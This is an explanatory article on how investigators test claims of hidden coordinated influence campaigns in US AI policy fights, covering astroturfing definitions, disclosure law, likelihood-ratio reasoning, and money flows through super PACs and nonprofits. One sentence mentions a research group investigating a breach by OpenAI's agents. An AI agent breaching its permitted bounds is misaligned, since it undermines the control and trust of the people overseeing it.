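# Methods for detecting coordinated influence campaigns in AI policy debates

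## What counts as a coordinated influence campaign

An influence campaign is a planned effort by an identifiable sponsor to change what the public or officials think or do about a policy. Most such campaigns are an ordinary part of politics. In the United States, the argument over how to regulate artificial intelligence has drawn in technology companies, investors, charities and political committees, and people on every side accuse the others of campaigning with hidden money or under central direction. Journalists, academics and government auditors can check these accusations by reading election, tax and lobbying records, mapping who funds whom, testing whether public comments come from real people, and looking for social media accounts that behave too much alike. What they can establish depends a good deal on the exact accusation, which the usual terms ("lobbying", "astroturf", "front group",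 "coordinated") leave unclear.

### Lobbying, advocacy, astroturfing and front groups

Advocacy, the broadest of these terms, covers any open attempt to persuade people about a policy, whether by report, advertisement, speech or petition. Lobbying is advocacy aimed at legislation or other official decisions, and US law defines it in two ways.

Lobbying disclosure rules depend on contact with officials. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress, explains that tax law also counts "grassroots lobbying", meaning appeals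 to the public to press legislators. A charity that runs an advertisement asking viewers to call their senator about a bill is therefore lobbying for tax purposes, even if it has contacted no official. Nonpartisan research generally falls outside the tax definition, but one appeals court held that articles urging readers to react to general policy positions could be lobbying even if they concerned no particular bill.

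Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored effort as the spontaneous action of ordinary citizens. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace the word to 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received a pile of letters against a higher alcohol tax and supposedly remarked that he could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. They also ask who wrote the letters. The alcohol lobby might have written and posted them all, paid other people to do so, or drafted a text that real citizens then chose to sign. People still use "astroturfing" for all three practices.

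Scholars have not settled on a definition. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, treat political astroturfing as centrally coordinated disinformation in which participants pose as independent citizens. *Serf and Turf* (2011), a study of paid online crowds, requires only that a campaign be sponsored and disguised. The looser definition works better for policy disputes because an astroturfed message can be accurate, and a politician who publishes a falsehood under their own name is not astroturfing.

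Alloing and colleagues sort cases by asking whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the people taking part are who they appear to be. The answers can come apart:

- In 2014 the Canadian telecommunications company Bell encouraged employees to post favourable reviews of its apps. The sponsor hid and the reviewers were not ordinary customers. Bell paid a fine.
- Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles, was the work of a public relations agency for the bottle manufacturers. The supporters were real; they did not know whom they were supporting.
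- Tweets in the name of Amazon employees argued against a union. Amazon's part was plain enough, but the authors classify the voices as inauthentic.

Friends of Glass is also an example of a front group, an organisation that appears independent but that an undisclosed sponsor created or controls. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* applies the term more loosely, to groups that tobacco companies "created and/or funded", usually with the tie hidden or played down. But funding alone is a poor test, because nearly every think tank and charity has funders, and many held their views before they were funded. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, another study of the tobacco industry, distinguishes the allies that tobacco companies recruited, such as restaurants and tobacco growers, from those they fabricated. The recruited allies existed independently of the companies and had interests of their own, even if they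 were wrong about smoking bans.

Halden, a hypothetical company that sells AI software for screening job applicants, opposes a state bill requiring yearly outside audits of such software. It is engaging in open advocacy when it buys a newspaper advertisement in its own name arguing that audits would cost small employers too much.

Suppose instead that the speakers are forty shop owners who use the software and dislike the bill. They send their legislators a letter that Halden drafted, and each owner says that Halden drafted it. They are coordinating openly. If Halden also pays each owner $200 and they disclose the payment, a legislator may think less of the letters but still knows what they are. The campaign becomes astroturfing when Halden asks the owners to leave out the lines about the draft and the payment. The people, their opinions and the money are the same, but the legislator now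 believes that forty citizens each wrote independently. If Halden's public relations agency sends the letters through a "Main Street Hiring Alliance" whose website doesn't mention Halden, the campaign also uses a front group. If the agency runs short of shop owners and invents some, some of the supporters are fake as well. None of these classifications depends on whether the audits really are too expensive.

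Real cases can fall between these steps. *Trend Alert* (2021) describes an Indian election campaign in which a political organisation asked supporters to post on a common plan. The study expresses little doubt that the support was genuine, and contrasts it with Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign, which hired people to post. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines software that supplies real users with centrally written messages for their own accounts. One vendor, Greenfly, offers to "synchronize an army of advocates". Real people posting a common script are coordinated, but whether they are astroturfing depends on what their readers can find out about the script and its sponsor.

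### Four claims in one accusation

An accusation of a hidden campaign usually claims that somebody paid for it, that the participants coordinated their actions, that they concealed this from the audience, and that the campaign had an effect. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

Payment is the easiest to document, through a filing, a contract or a grant announcement. Establishing arrangement takes more, such as instructions, a shared draft or testimony from someone who was present. Payment alone does not establish it, because a donor may have found a group that already agreed. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House draw a similar distinction in their lobbying guidance. An organisation that helps choose lobbyists or design strategy "actively participates", while one that only donates, pays dues or attends a general meeting has a passive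 role. Similar messages do not establish arrangement either, because people who share beliefs or have just read the same alarming news tend to write much the same thing in the same week.

Establishing concealment requires knowing who was behind a message and what its audience was told. A sponsor named in both a press release and the advertisement is not hidden, even if few people noticed. Effect is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. After losing a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points, Al Olszewski told reporters that there was "no way as a grassroots person" he could compete with the money AI-backed groups were spending (News Times, 2026). He may be right, but donors also like to back candidates they expect to win, so a wide margin would be likely even if the spending had little effect.

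Paying for advocacy and coordinating it with others are both usually lawful. The official guidance lists "coordination with the lobbying activities of others" among ordinary lobbying activities. The main exception concerns elections, where "coordination" is a technical term for a spender working with a candidate or party. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political-Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the Court's decision of June 30, 2026 let parties spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates, but kept the ban on such coordination by outside groups. That ban does not cover two advocacy groups that plan a campaign together. Concealment can also be lawful, since some organisations need not name their donors publicly.

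Accusers seldom distinguish between claims about coordination, money and effect. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI through a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies, nonprofits and advocacy groups. "Premeditated" is a claim about coordination, but a network of funders and grantees is mostly evidence about money. The article's headline, which says the network coordinates a "narrative", also suggests an effect. Neutral reporting can blur these claims too. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, a guide to political spending by both camps, ends by calling the fight over AI policy "coordinated, well-funded and poised to influence the 2026 midterms". The guide's lists of donors and affiliated committees amply support "well-funded", but they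 support "coordinated" only within each camp, and the influence on the midterms is a forecast.

### The legal vehicles

What an investigator can find out depends heavily on the legal form a sponsor chooses. Five forms recur in the AI debate. The table below follows Chung for tax-exempt groups and the official guidance for lobbying firms. For super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, it follows the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* and the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

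| Vehicle | Lobbying | Elections | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited; private foundations pay tax on any lobbying expenditure | None | A public annual tax return, including political activity. Private foundations' large donors are public; other charities report theirs only to the tax authority |
| Advocacy organisation, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | A public annual return with the size of large gifts but no donor names. Certain donors, if it pays for election advertising |
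| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | As for a 501(c)(4) | As for a 501(c)(4) | As for a 501(c)(4) |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending for or against candidates, but no gifts to them and no coordination with them | Its donors, to the Federal Election Commission |
| Lobbying firm | Its business, on behalf of clients | Not its function | Each client worth more than $3,500 a quarter, quarterly activity reports, and certain political contributions twice a year |

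Two of these limits are vague. A charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what it does. It can instead choose a numerical test, which lets it spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares after that, up to $1 million a year, before a tax applies. Very few charities choose this test, and the rest are judged case by case. The "primary activity" of a 501(c)(4) is also judged case by case. The Internal Revenue Service proposed clearer rules for these groups in 2013 and received a record number of comments, but it never finished the rules, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones.

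Groups also combine these forms. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a donor is an organisation, the original source of the money may not appear. Both main camps in the AI debate pair super PACs with a 501(c)(4). Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, has links to Build American AI, which need not name its donors. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three political committees. Anyone who treats this structure as a sign of bad faith must apply that judgement to both camps.

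### The parties

Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a bipartisan consensus that Congress needs to set more rules for AI. Much of the disagreement is over how strict the rules should be and whether states may write their own, so the camps do not divide neatly into people for and against regulation.

One camp consists of companies and investors who want light rules or a single set of national ones. Its main super PAC, Leading the Future, reported raising more than $125 million by February 2026. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Axios. Meta funds its own super PACs, partly to fight state AI bills. The camp usually argues that separate state laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as an advertisement quoted by KERA News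 (2026) put it. The advertisement attacked Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored one of those laws. Critics mainly accuse this camp of using money, some of it untraceable, to frighten legislators out of regulating.

AI safety groups hold that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and they press for testing, oversight and sometimes a slowdown. Much of their funding comes from a few large donors. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one of these, Coefficient Giving, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents. Many people in these groups belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to work out how to do the most good. Opponents accuse them of running a single donor-directed operation, a "doomer industrial complex", behind many apparently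 separate organisations. Trump administration officials have also attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a Department of War post from mid-September 2026, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Those remarks condemn the movement's ideas but don't allege that donors secretly direct it. Critics of the attacks answer that they distract from a worry the public already has, and Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That result makes it hard to call the worry a fringe view, though it doesn't show how people came to hold it.

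Some AI companies, Anthropic above all, ask for regulation. Anthropic supports state AI laws, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it had given $20 million to Public First Action. Its accusers allege regulatory capture, meaning that it talks up the danger of AI to win rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Some add that the company is an arm of effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is considered a key figure in the movement's early days and now denies any link. Anthropic gave as a company, whereas Axios's list of Leading the Future's donors includes OpenAI's Brockman but not OpenAI itself, so press accounts that cast the election spending as a duel between the two companies, as many do, oversimplify a little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also issued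 warnings about AI alongside Amodei in September.

Finally, some critics distrust all of the above. Many of them care most about existing harms, such as biased hiring software or surveillance, and suspect that promises of superhuman AI and warnings about it both flatter the companies building it. The blog Pixel Envy, in *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, looked at the two sides' spending and found little reason for confidence in American AI policy whichever side won. The usual complaint against these critics concerns the effects of their views more than secret sponsors. AI safety advocates say that people who dismiss warnings of catastrophe as marketing end up helping the companies that want no rules. But some of the critics' organisations also depend on foundation grants, so the same questions about who funds and directs them apply.

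## Framing an accusation so that evidence can refute it

An investigator can test an accusation only if some possible finding would count against it. Many accusations in AI policy debates don't meet this condition, mostly because they are vague and occasionally because the accuser treats every reply as evidence of guilt. The investigator can usually fix this by writing the accusation as a specific claim, listing other explanations for the same facts, and recording what the claim and each alternative predict before looking for more evidence.

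### Turning a charge into a claim

In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, accuses donors around Anthropic and effective altruism of using "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors" to "launder donor intent". "Captive" and "launder" imply that the donors give orders and hide them. The paper's headline evidence is $5.9 billion already given and $37.8 billion pledged. Those figures could be correct even if the donors had never told anyone what to say.

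A testable claim states who acted, who paid or directed them, what they did and when. For example, an investigator might claim that between January and June 2026, staff at Foundation X told Think Tank Y, a grantee, to publish a report opposing preemption (a federal law overriding state AI laws), and that Y hid the request from its readers. An email containing the request would support this claim, and a finished draft of the report from 2025 would count heavily against it. If the investigator can establish only the grant, they can claim only that X funds Y and Y opposes preemption, which describes ordinary philanthropy.

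The evidence an accusation needs depends largely on its verb. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an analyst must show before concluding that a government encouraged, shaped, coordinated or ordered a campaign, a scale borrowed from cyber security. For "encouraged", it can be enough that officials repeat the message and that it suits their policy. "Shaped" needs signs of informal contact, such as shared board seats, or messages that change when the government's do. "Coordinated" needs something like a contract, technical help or an exchange of information, and "ordered" needs proof of command. The same scale works for a donor and a grantee, though "encouraged" then means very little, since donors naturally repeat the arguments of groups they agree with. Saying that a donor "directed" a grantee is close to saying that it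 "ordered" the grantee's campaign.

Other verbs are too vague to place on the scale. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, complain about labels such as "Kremlin-backed", which leave the government's role unclear. Aiden Buzzetti, the Bull Moose Project's president, similarly describes AI safety groups as "backed by Anthropic" in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*. This could mean that Anthropic funds the groups, advises them or merely agrees with them.

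### Rival explanations

People may take the same position without anyone telling them to because they share beliefs, are reacting to the same news event, or have a funder that chose groups that already agreed with it.

These explanations could all apply to the coverage funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that gives reporters grants and pays the salaries of fellows in newsrooms. The Dossier, in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, calls Tarbell's work "an influence operation" for donors who fear AI. By Tarbell's own figures, the payments average more than $7,600 an article. The Dossier concedes that no public memo shows orders to reporters, but it treats Tarbell's defence, that an independent panel judges the applications, as an admission that somebody is choosing the stories. By that reasoning, a memo would prove the charge, the lack of a memo would show how the operation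 works, and a denial would help confirm it.

The underlying suspicion is still reasonable. A funder that picks the pitches can tilt coverage without touching a draft. To test it, an investigator could write down predictions like these:

- If donors direct the coverage, a reporter's stories should change after the award, and change again when the donors' priorities do.
- If Tarbell picks reporters who already agree with it, their stories should look much the same before and after, and rejected applicants should be less worried about AI than successful ones.
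- If worried reporters are simply the ones who apply, the rejected applicants should be worried too.
- If the news itself explains the coverage, reporters without Tarbell's money should write similar stories in the same weeks.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and some of the available evidence does little to distinguish them. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports Tarbell's statement that it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* quotes Tarbell as describing a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. An organisation would make both statements whether or not they were true, so the applications Tarbell rejected would be far more informative.

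The charge of concealment is easier to check, and it looks weak. The Dossier complains that readers cannot know a billionaire's foundation is funding a story, but its article opens by describing the line at the end of such stories that names Tarbell, which publishes a list of its funders. In one case, the Washington Examiner notes, NBC's disclosure also named one of those funders, an AI safety group called the Future of Life Institute. The Dossier could fairly complain instead that readers often have to look up the original donor themselves.

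Writing the predictions down first stops an accuser from counting any outcome as evidence of coordination, a form of cheating that is often unintentional. Without written predictions, an accuser can call ten groups' statements synchronised if they come out on the same day, or say that somebody staggered them to look natural if they come out over two weeks.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

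The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. It works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a set of social media accounts is part of a paid campaign. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The accounts all make the same argument the day after major AI news. The probability of that pattern is 0.9 if there is a campaign and 0.7 if there isn't, because people react to news, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. Out of 1,000 such sets of accounts, 100 would be campaigns. The pattern would appear in 90 of those and in 630 of the other 900. Campaigns therefore make up 90 of the 720 sets with the pattern, so seeing it raises the investigator's estimate only from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

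Now suppose the posts instead contain payment-tracking codes, which let a marketing agency count the clicks that each paid poster brings in. Perhaps only half of campaigns use them, so the probability of finding them in a campaign is 0.5. The probability of finding them in any other set of posts is only 0.005, since someone might occasionally copy a link from a paid post. The likelihood ratio is 100. Among the 1,000 sets, about 50 campaigns and 4.5 others would contain the codes, which raises the probability of a campaign to about 92 percent. Next-day posting is more typical of campaigns, but the codes are far better evidence because they are so rare elsewhere. Accusers tend to emphasize the first probability ("this is exactly what a campaign would look like") and omit the second.

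If the investigator looks for the codes and finds none, the probability falls only to about 5 percent, since half of campaigns don't use them. The result also depends on the starting probability. If it were 1 percent instead of 10, finding the codes would raise it to about 50 percent. Nobody knows the true rate of hidden campaigns in AI policy, so it makes sense to calculate the result for several starting probabilities.

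Weak signs are easy to overcount. Five independent signs, each as weak as the next-day posting, would together raise a 10 percent probability to about 28 percent. But a shared slogan, a shared hashtag and a burst of posts on one afternoon may all come from a single news story, in which case they should count as roughly one sign. The Carnegie Endowment's *Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (2022) describes a June 2022 workshop where about thirty leading investigators warned that several weak signals do not always add up to a strong one.

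Smith and colleagues come close to this mistake in a case study of a website associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of a well-known Russian troll farm. Their list of suspicious features includes a server shared with about 1,700 other sites and free security certificates renewed roughly every 90 days. They grant that harmless sites have these features too, but argue that the combination increases confidence. The increase can't be large, because the likelihood ratio of such common features must be close to 1. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the known link to Prigozhin.

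Another investigation is more convincing. After the European Union banned the Russian broadcaster RT in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for substitute websites. They counted a site as RT's only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as a server address and a Google Analytics account, and unrelated sites seldom share an analytics account.

### Grades of evidence

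Pamment and Smith sort evidence about influence operations into three types. Technical evidence covers traces such as domain ownership and financial ties. Behavioural evidence concerns how accounts post and amplify one another. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who stands to benefit. They add a legal and ethical check on whether publicly blaming someone is proportionate. They also distinguish open sources from platforms' private data and governments' classified data, which outsiders rarely see.

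The easiest evidence to collect is often the weakest. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published investigations and found that 83 percent analysed narratives, while only 15 percent checked who owned a web domain. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's. They also warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because one actor can make an operation look like another's. In a fight over AI law, the more ordinary difficulty is that many companies and groups gain from almost any bill.

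The investigators at the Carnegie Endowment workshop rated financial records, private planning chats and shared advertising accounts as strong evidence, and content that merely suits a known actor's aims as weak evidence. Those from industry were sceptical of network graphs presented without an explanation of what the connections mean. The table below adapts the investigators' ranking to policy disputes and grades each kind of evidence separately on how strongly it indicates payment and how strongly it indicates direction.

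| Evidence | For payment | For direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that specifies the messages | Strong | Strong |
| Admission or sworn testimony from someone involved | Strong | Strong, if the witness saw the instructions |
| Payment-tracking codes in posts | Strong | Medium: they show what people were promoting, not who approved the words |
| Grant in a tax return | Strong | Weak |
| Shared directors or senior staff | Weak | Medium |
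| Identical unusual wording | Weak | Medium, if no public source explains it |
| Shared address or accountant | Weak | Weak |
| Same argument at the same time | Weak | Weak |
| Friendships, past jobs, attendance at the same events | Weak | Weak |

Smith and colleagues regard financial evidence as often the strongest kind, but find that investigators using open sources can rarely get it. It is easier to get in US policy disputes than in the Russian cases, because US election, tax and lobbying filings make some of it public.

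*Attributing Endless Mayfly*, a case study of one disinformation operation, describes attribution as an estimate of probability unless there is a confession or definitive proof. Investigators often express this estimate as a level of confidence. In Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), high confidence generally requires high-quality information, moderate confidence means that the information is credible but lacks quality or corroboration, and low confidence means that it is questionable or fragmentary. Even high confidence "still carries a risk of being wrong". Confidence can also differ between claims in the same investigation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* relies on payment-tracking links, which are strong evidence that a particular marketing firm ran a campaign but much weaker evidence of which client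 paid for it.

### The investigators' own interests

Many people who investigate campaigns over AI policy have taken a side themselves. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog on AI companies. Its donation page, *The Midas Project*, rules out direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and gifts from their leaders, but not money from foundations and individuals with strong views on AI. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, previously worked at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, according to Manifund's *Tyler Johnston*, where he also reported early funding of about $50,000 in the bank plus pending grants. Johnston ranked his own organisation first in a charity vote on an effective altruism forum. The vote gives some idea of his social circle, but not of who, if anyone, directs his work.

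Transformer, a publication about AI policy, is a project of the Tarbell Center. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer says that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, that funders have no say over its stories, and that it will disclose the relationship when it reports on them. Tarbell's other funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

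On the other side, the Bull Moose Project reported revenue of $120,866 on its 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Bull Moose Project Inc*. The public copy withholds donors' names, as the law allows for a 501(c)(4). Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, points out that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former chief of staff to President Trump oversees. Compass Professional, which prepared the return, has the same address, and the institute's leaders founded the firm, according to LittleSis' *Conservative Partnership Institute*. These links show that the two organisations are connected, but not that the institute requested or paid for the report on Anthropic.

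According to Model Republic, Jordan Schachtel, the author of The Dossier, is senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against "red tape" on AI. So an adviser to an advocacy group is attacking Tarbell, whose own publication is investigating that group. Model Republic also has a stake in the argument.

Interests like these are a reason to check the work. They can affect which targets an investigator picks and which awkward facts are left out. They also make a damaging claim more likely to appear whether or not it is true, so its publication should count for less as evidence. But they do not change what is in a document. In Hashim (2026), *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Transformer's editor named the directors of Innovation Council Action using a Utah company filing that a hostile reader can also look up. Investigators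 with a stake may also be the only ones willing to do the work. Model Republic, for example, traced more than 8,000 posts, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

Checking a group's claims sometimes reveals errors. The Bull Moose Project states in its summary that 99.8 percent of its donor network's political giving, more than $611 million in all, went to Democrats. In the press release, Buzzetti gives the same percentage for donations by a different group, Anthropic's founders, board and employees. At least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong, regardless of who funds the Bull Moose Project.

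Investigators without a stake in AI policy have incentives too. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment workshop worried that needing attention from funders and the media could lead investigators to inflate their claims. Journalists can then make an accusation look better supported than it is by quoting the accuser's allies as if they were independent sources. Pixel Envy criticised the New York Post for reporting the Bull Moose Project's findings alongside a quotation from the head of Build American AI, without telling readers who funds that group.

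### The reversal test

Investigators can check for bias by swapping the sides and keeping the evidence the same. Two of the three Innovation Council Action directors that Hashim found in the filing are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposes AI regulation. The group also repeats Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture. Craft replied that it is not a donor and is not involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. If two of the three directors of an AI safety group worked for Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving gave the same reply, an investigator might accept the reply or call the group a front, but should reach the same verdict on Innovation Council Action. In both cases the shared directors could easily be used to control the group, but an investigator would still need evidence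 that somebody had used them that way.

The Dossier's argument is weak when tested the same way. If sympathetic coverage and a backer with strong views are enough to qualify as an influence operation, then an attack on AI safety journalism by an adviser to Innovation Council Action looks like one too.

Transformer has applied the test to the camp its main funder supports. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises AI safety groups for using a 501(c)(4) to obscure their donors, and credits Leading the Future with naming all the donors to its super PAC. It adds that Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors. The article is modest evidence against the idea that Coefficient Giving dictates Transformer's coverage, since a controlling donor would have had a reason to block it.

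The two sides may still deserve different verdicts if a factual difference justifies it. For example, stories that Tarbell funds carry a line naming Tarbell, while most of the influencer posts that Model Republic found gave no sign of sponsorship. A consistent standard can also still be a bad one. Someone who treats every grant as proof of control, whichever side receives it, will pass the reversal test but accuse many innocent people.

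## Tracing money through election, tax and grant records

No single US record of payments covers every kind of payer, so investigators often have to check the records of both the payer and the recipient. For example, a nonprofit can keep its donors private, but a super PAC or foundation that gives it money has to report the gift.

| Record | Who files | What it shows | How late | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
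| Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports | Super PACs, parties, federal candidates | Donors of more than $200, transfers, spending for or against each candidate | One or two days for most election spending; up to seven months for donors | Donors behind a nonprofit, most state-level money, subcontractors |
| Form 990 | Most larger charities, 501(c)(4)s and trade associations | Revenue, spending, officers' pay, grants above $5,000 | 4½ to 10½ months after the financial year ends | Donors' names |
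| Form 990-PF | Private foundations | Every grant, and large donors by name | The same | Gifts the founders make by other routes |
| Funders' grant databases | Funders that choose to | Recipient, amount, often the reason | Up to the funder | Up to the funder |
| Foreign-agent registrations | People doing political or publicity work in the US for foreign interests | Contracts, payments, contacts | Ten days after the agreement, then every six months | Anyone exempt, or who fails to register |

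### Election filings

The FEC publishes spending much faster than donations. PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of election spending, explains that groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, they must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Donors' names appear only in periodic reports, filed quarterly or monthly in an election year and half-yearly otherwise. Leading the Future received Andreessen Horowitz's first $25 million on August 22, 2025, but did not report it until January 30, 2026.

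A committee formed late in a campaign can spend money before voters can look up its donors. Building the Future, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network that backs supporters of data centres, began running advertisements in mid-October 2026. On December 1, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) showed $2.51 million of spending for one Senate candidate and no income, because the income figures stopped at September 30. The next regular reports, covering October 15 to November 23, were due a month after the election. MAGA Inc., a super PAC outside the AI networks, filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that period on December 3.

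FEC records cover only federal elections, so Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, had to search state databases to find that Brown gave $5,300 to a candidate for governor of Tennessee. Much larger sums also go to state politics. Axios reports that Meta put $45 million into a super PAC that fights state AI bills.

Trackers make the filings easier to search, but their compilers' choices affect the totals. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the site groups donors under AI companies by the employer each donor lists, so money listed under "Anthropic" may be personal gifts from its staff.

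### Leading the Future

In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Leading the Future had announced raising $100 million, but the committee had received $50.1 million by then. At the end of the year the announced figure was $125 million, while the committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, an affiliate of the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

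The $125 million is the broader figure because, according to NOTUS (2026), it included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The super PACs account for very little of the gap, since their only other donations that year were $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $250,000 from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software firm Palantir. The other $74 million or so must be money that donors had given to nonprofits, or had promised but not yet paid.

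Much of the $125 million had probably been pledged but not yet received. The network said it ended 2025 with $70 million in cash, so the other $55 million had either been spent or not yet arrived. The super PACs had spent only about $1 million. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, had planned an eight-figure advertising campaign to run until spring, but it would have had to spend more than $50 million within a few months of its launch to account for the rest.

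Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from Andreessen Horowitz. Yet the group's announced total rose by only about $15 million, to the "more than $140 million" that Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The earlier total probably already included part of the firm's second gift as a pledge. About $64 million of the new total did not yet appear in FEC records.

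Researchers can also count the same money twice. Andreessen Horowitz's gifts appear in the filings once under the firm's name and again as equal shares attributed to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In a complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog, listed $50 million from the firm and $25 million from each founder as if they were separate gifts. The complaint's list of donors therefore adds up to $125.1 million, which is $50 million too high, even though it appears to confirm the announced total.

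Leading the Future passes its money to other groups to spend. It gave $5 million each to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans, in December 2025 and again in February. It gave each another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that the group had taken in $25.03 million by October 14, all but $500,000 of it from Leading the Future. Think Big's biggest expense was $8.16 million against Alex Bores.

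Leading the Future's report for 2025 also lists a $500,000 donation to Build American AI. (NOTUS's wording wrongly suggests $5 million.) If Build American AI went ahead with its eight-figure campaign, almost all of the money came from unnamed donors. Build American AI is also the part of the network that paid social media influencers.

The super PACs' spending is also hard to follow, because nearly all of it goes to two companies that may be passing it on to others. According to the Campaign Legal Center's complaint, Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its money to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about 94 percent of its money to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in October 2025, and both use mail centres in Nevada as addresses. The complaint, which does not concern the PACs' donors, alleges that the companies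 are shells that illegally hide who received more than $10.5 million. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists two payments for digital advertising against Bores and names only Lantern as the payee. The companies could still be genuine contractors with one client, and it would take their contracts or bank records to find out. By late October the payments to them had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

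Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker by the technology writer Molly White, puts the whole network's income for this election cycle at $80.8 million and its election spending at $37.6 million. The income figure seems $5 million too high. The $5.5 million it lists for Think Big matches that group's 2025 receipts, $5 million of which came from Leading the Future, whose income the tracker had already counted. The corrected figure is about $75.9 million, all received by February. In late October the network still had about $34 million in cash.

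### Public First Action

In the other camp, money moves in the opposite direction, from the nonprofit, Public First Action, to the super PACs. FEC filings therefore list Public First Action as a donor but don't show who gave it the money.

Anthropic's first $20 million, in February 2026, is public because Anthropic announced it. So is a second $20 million, which Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported in July. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). No public filing confirms that total. One of the group's leaders, former congressman Brad Carson, told CNBC in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Google and X had also given.

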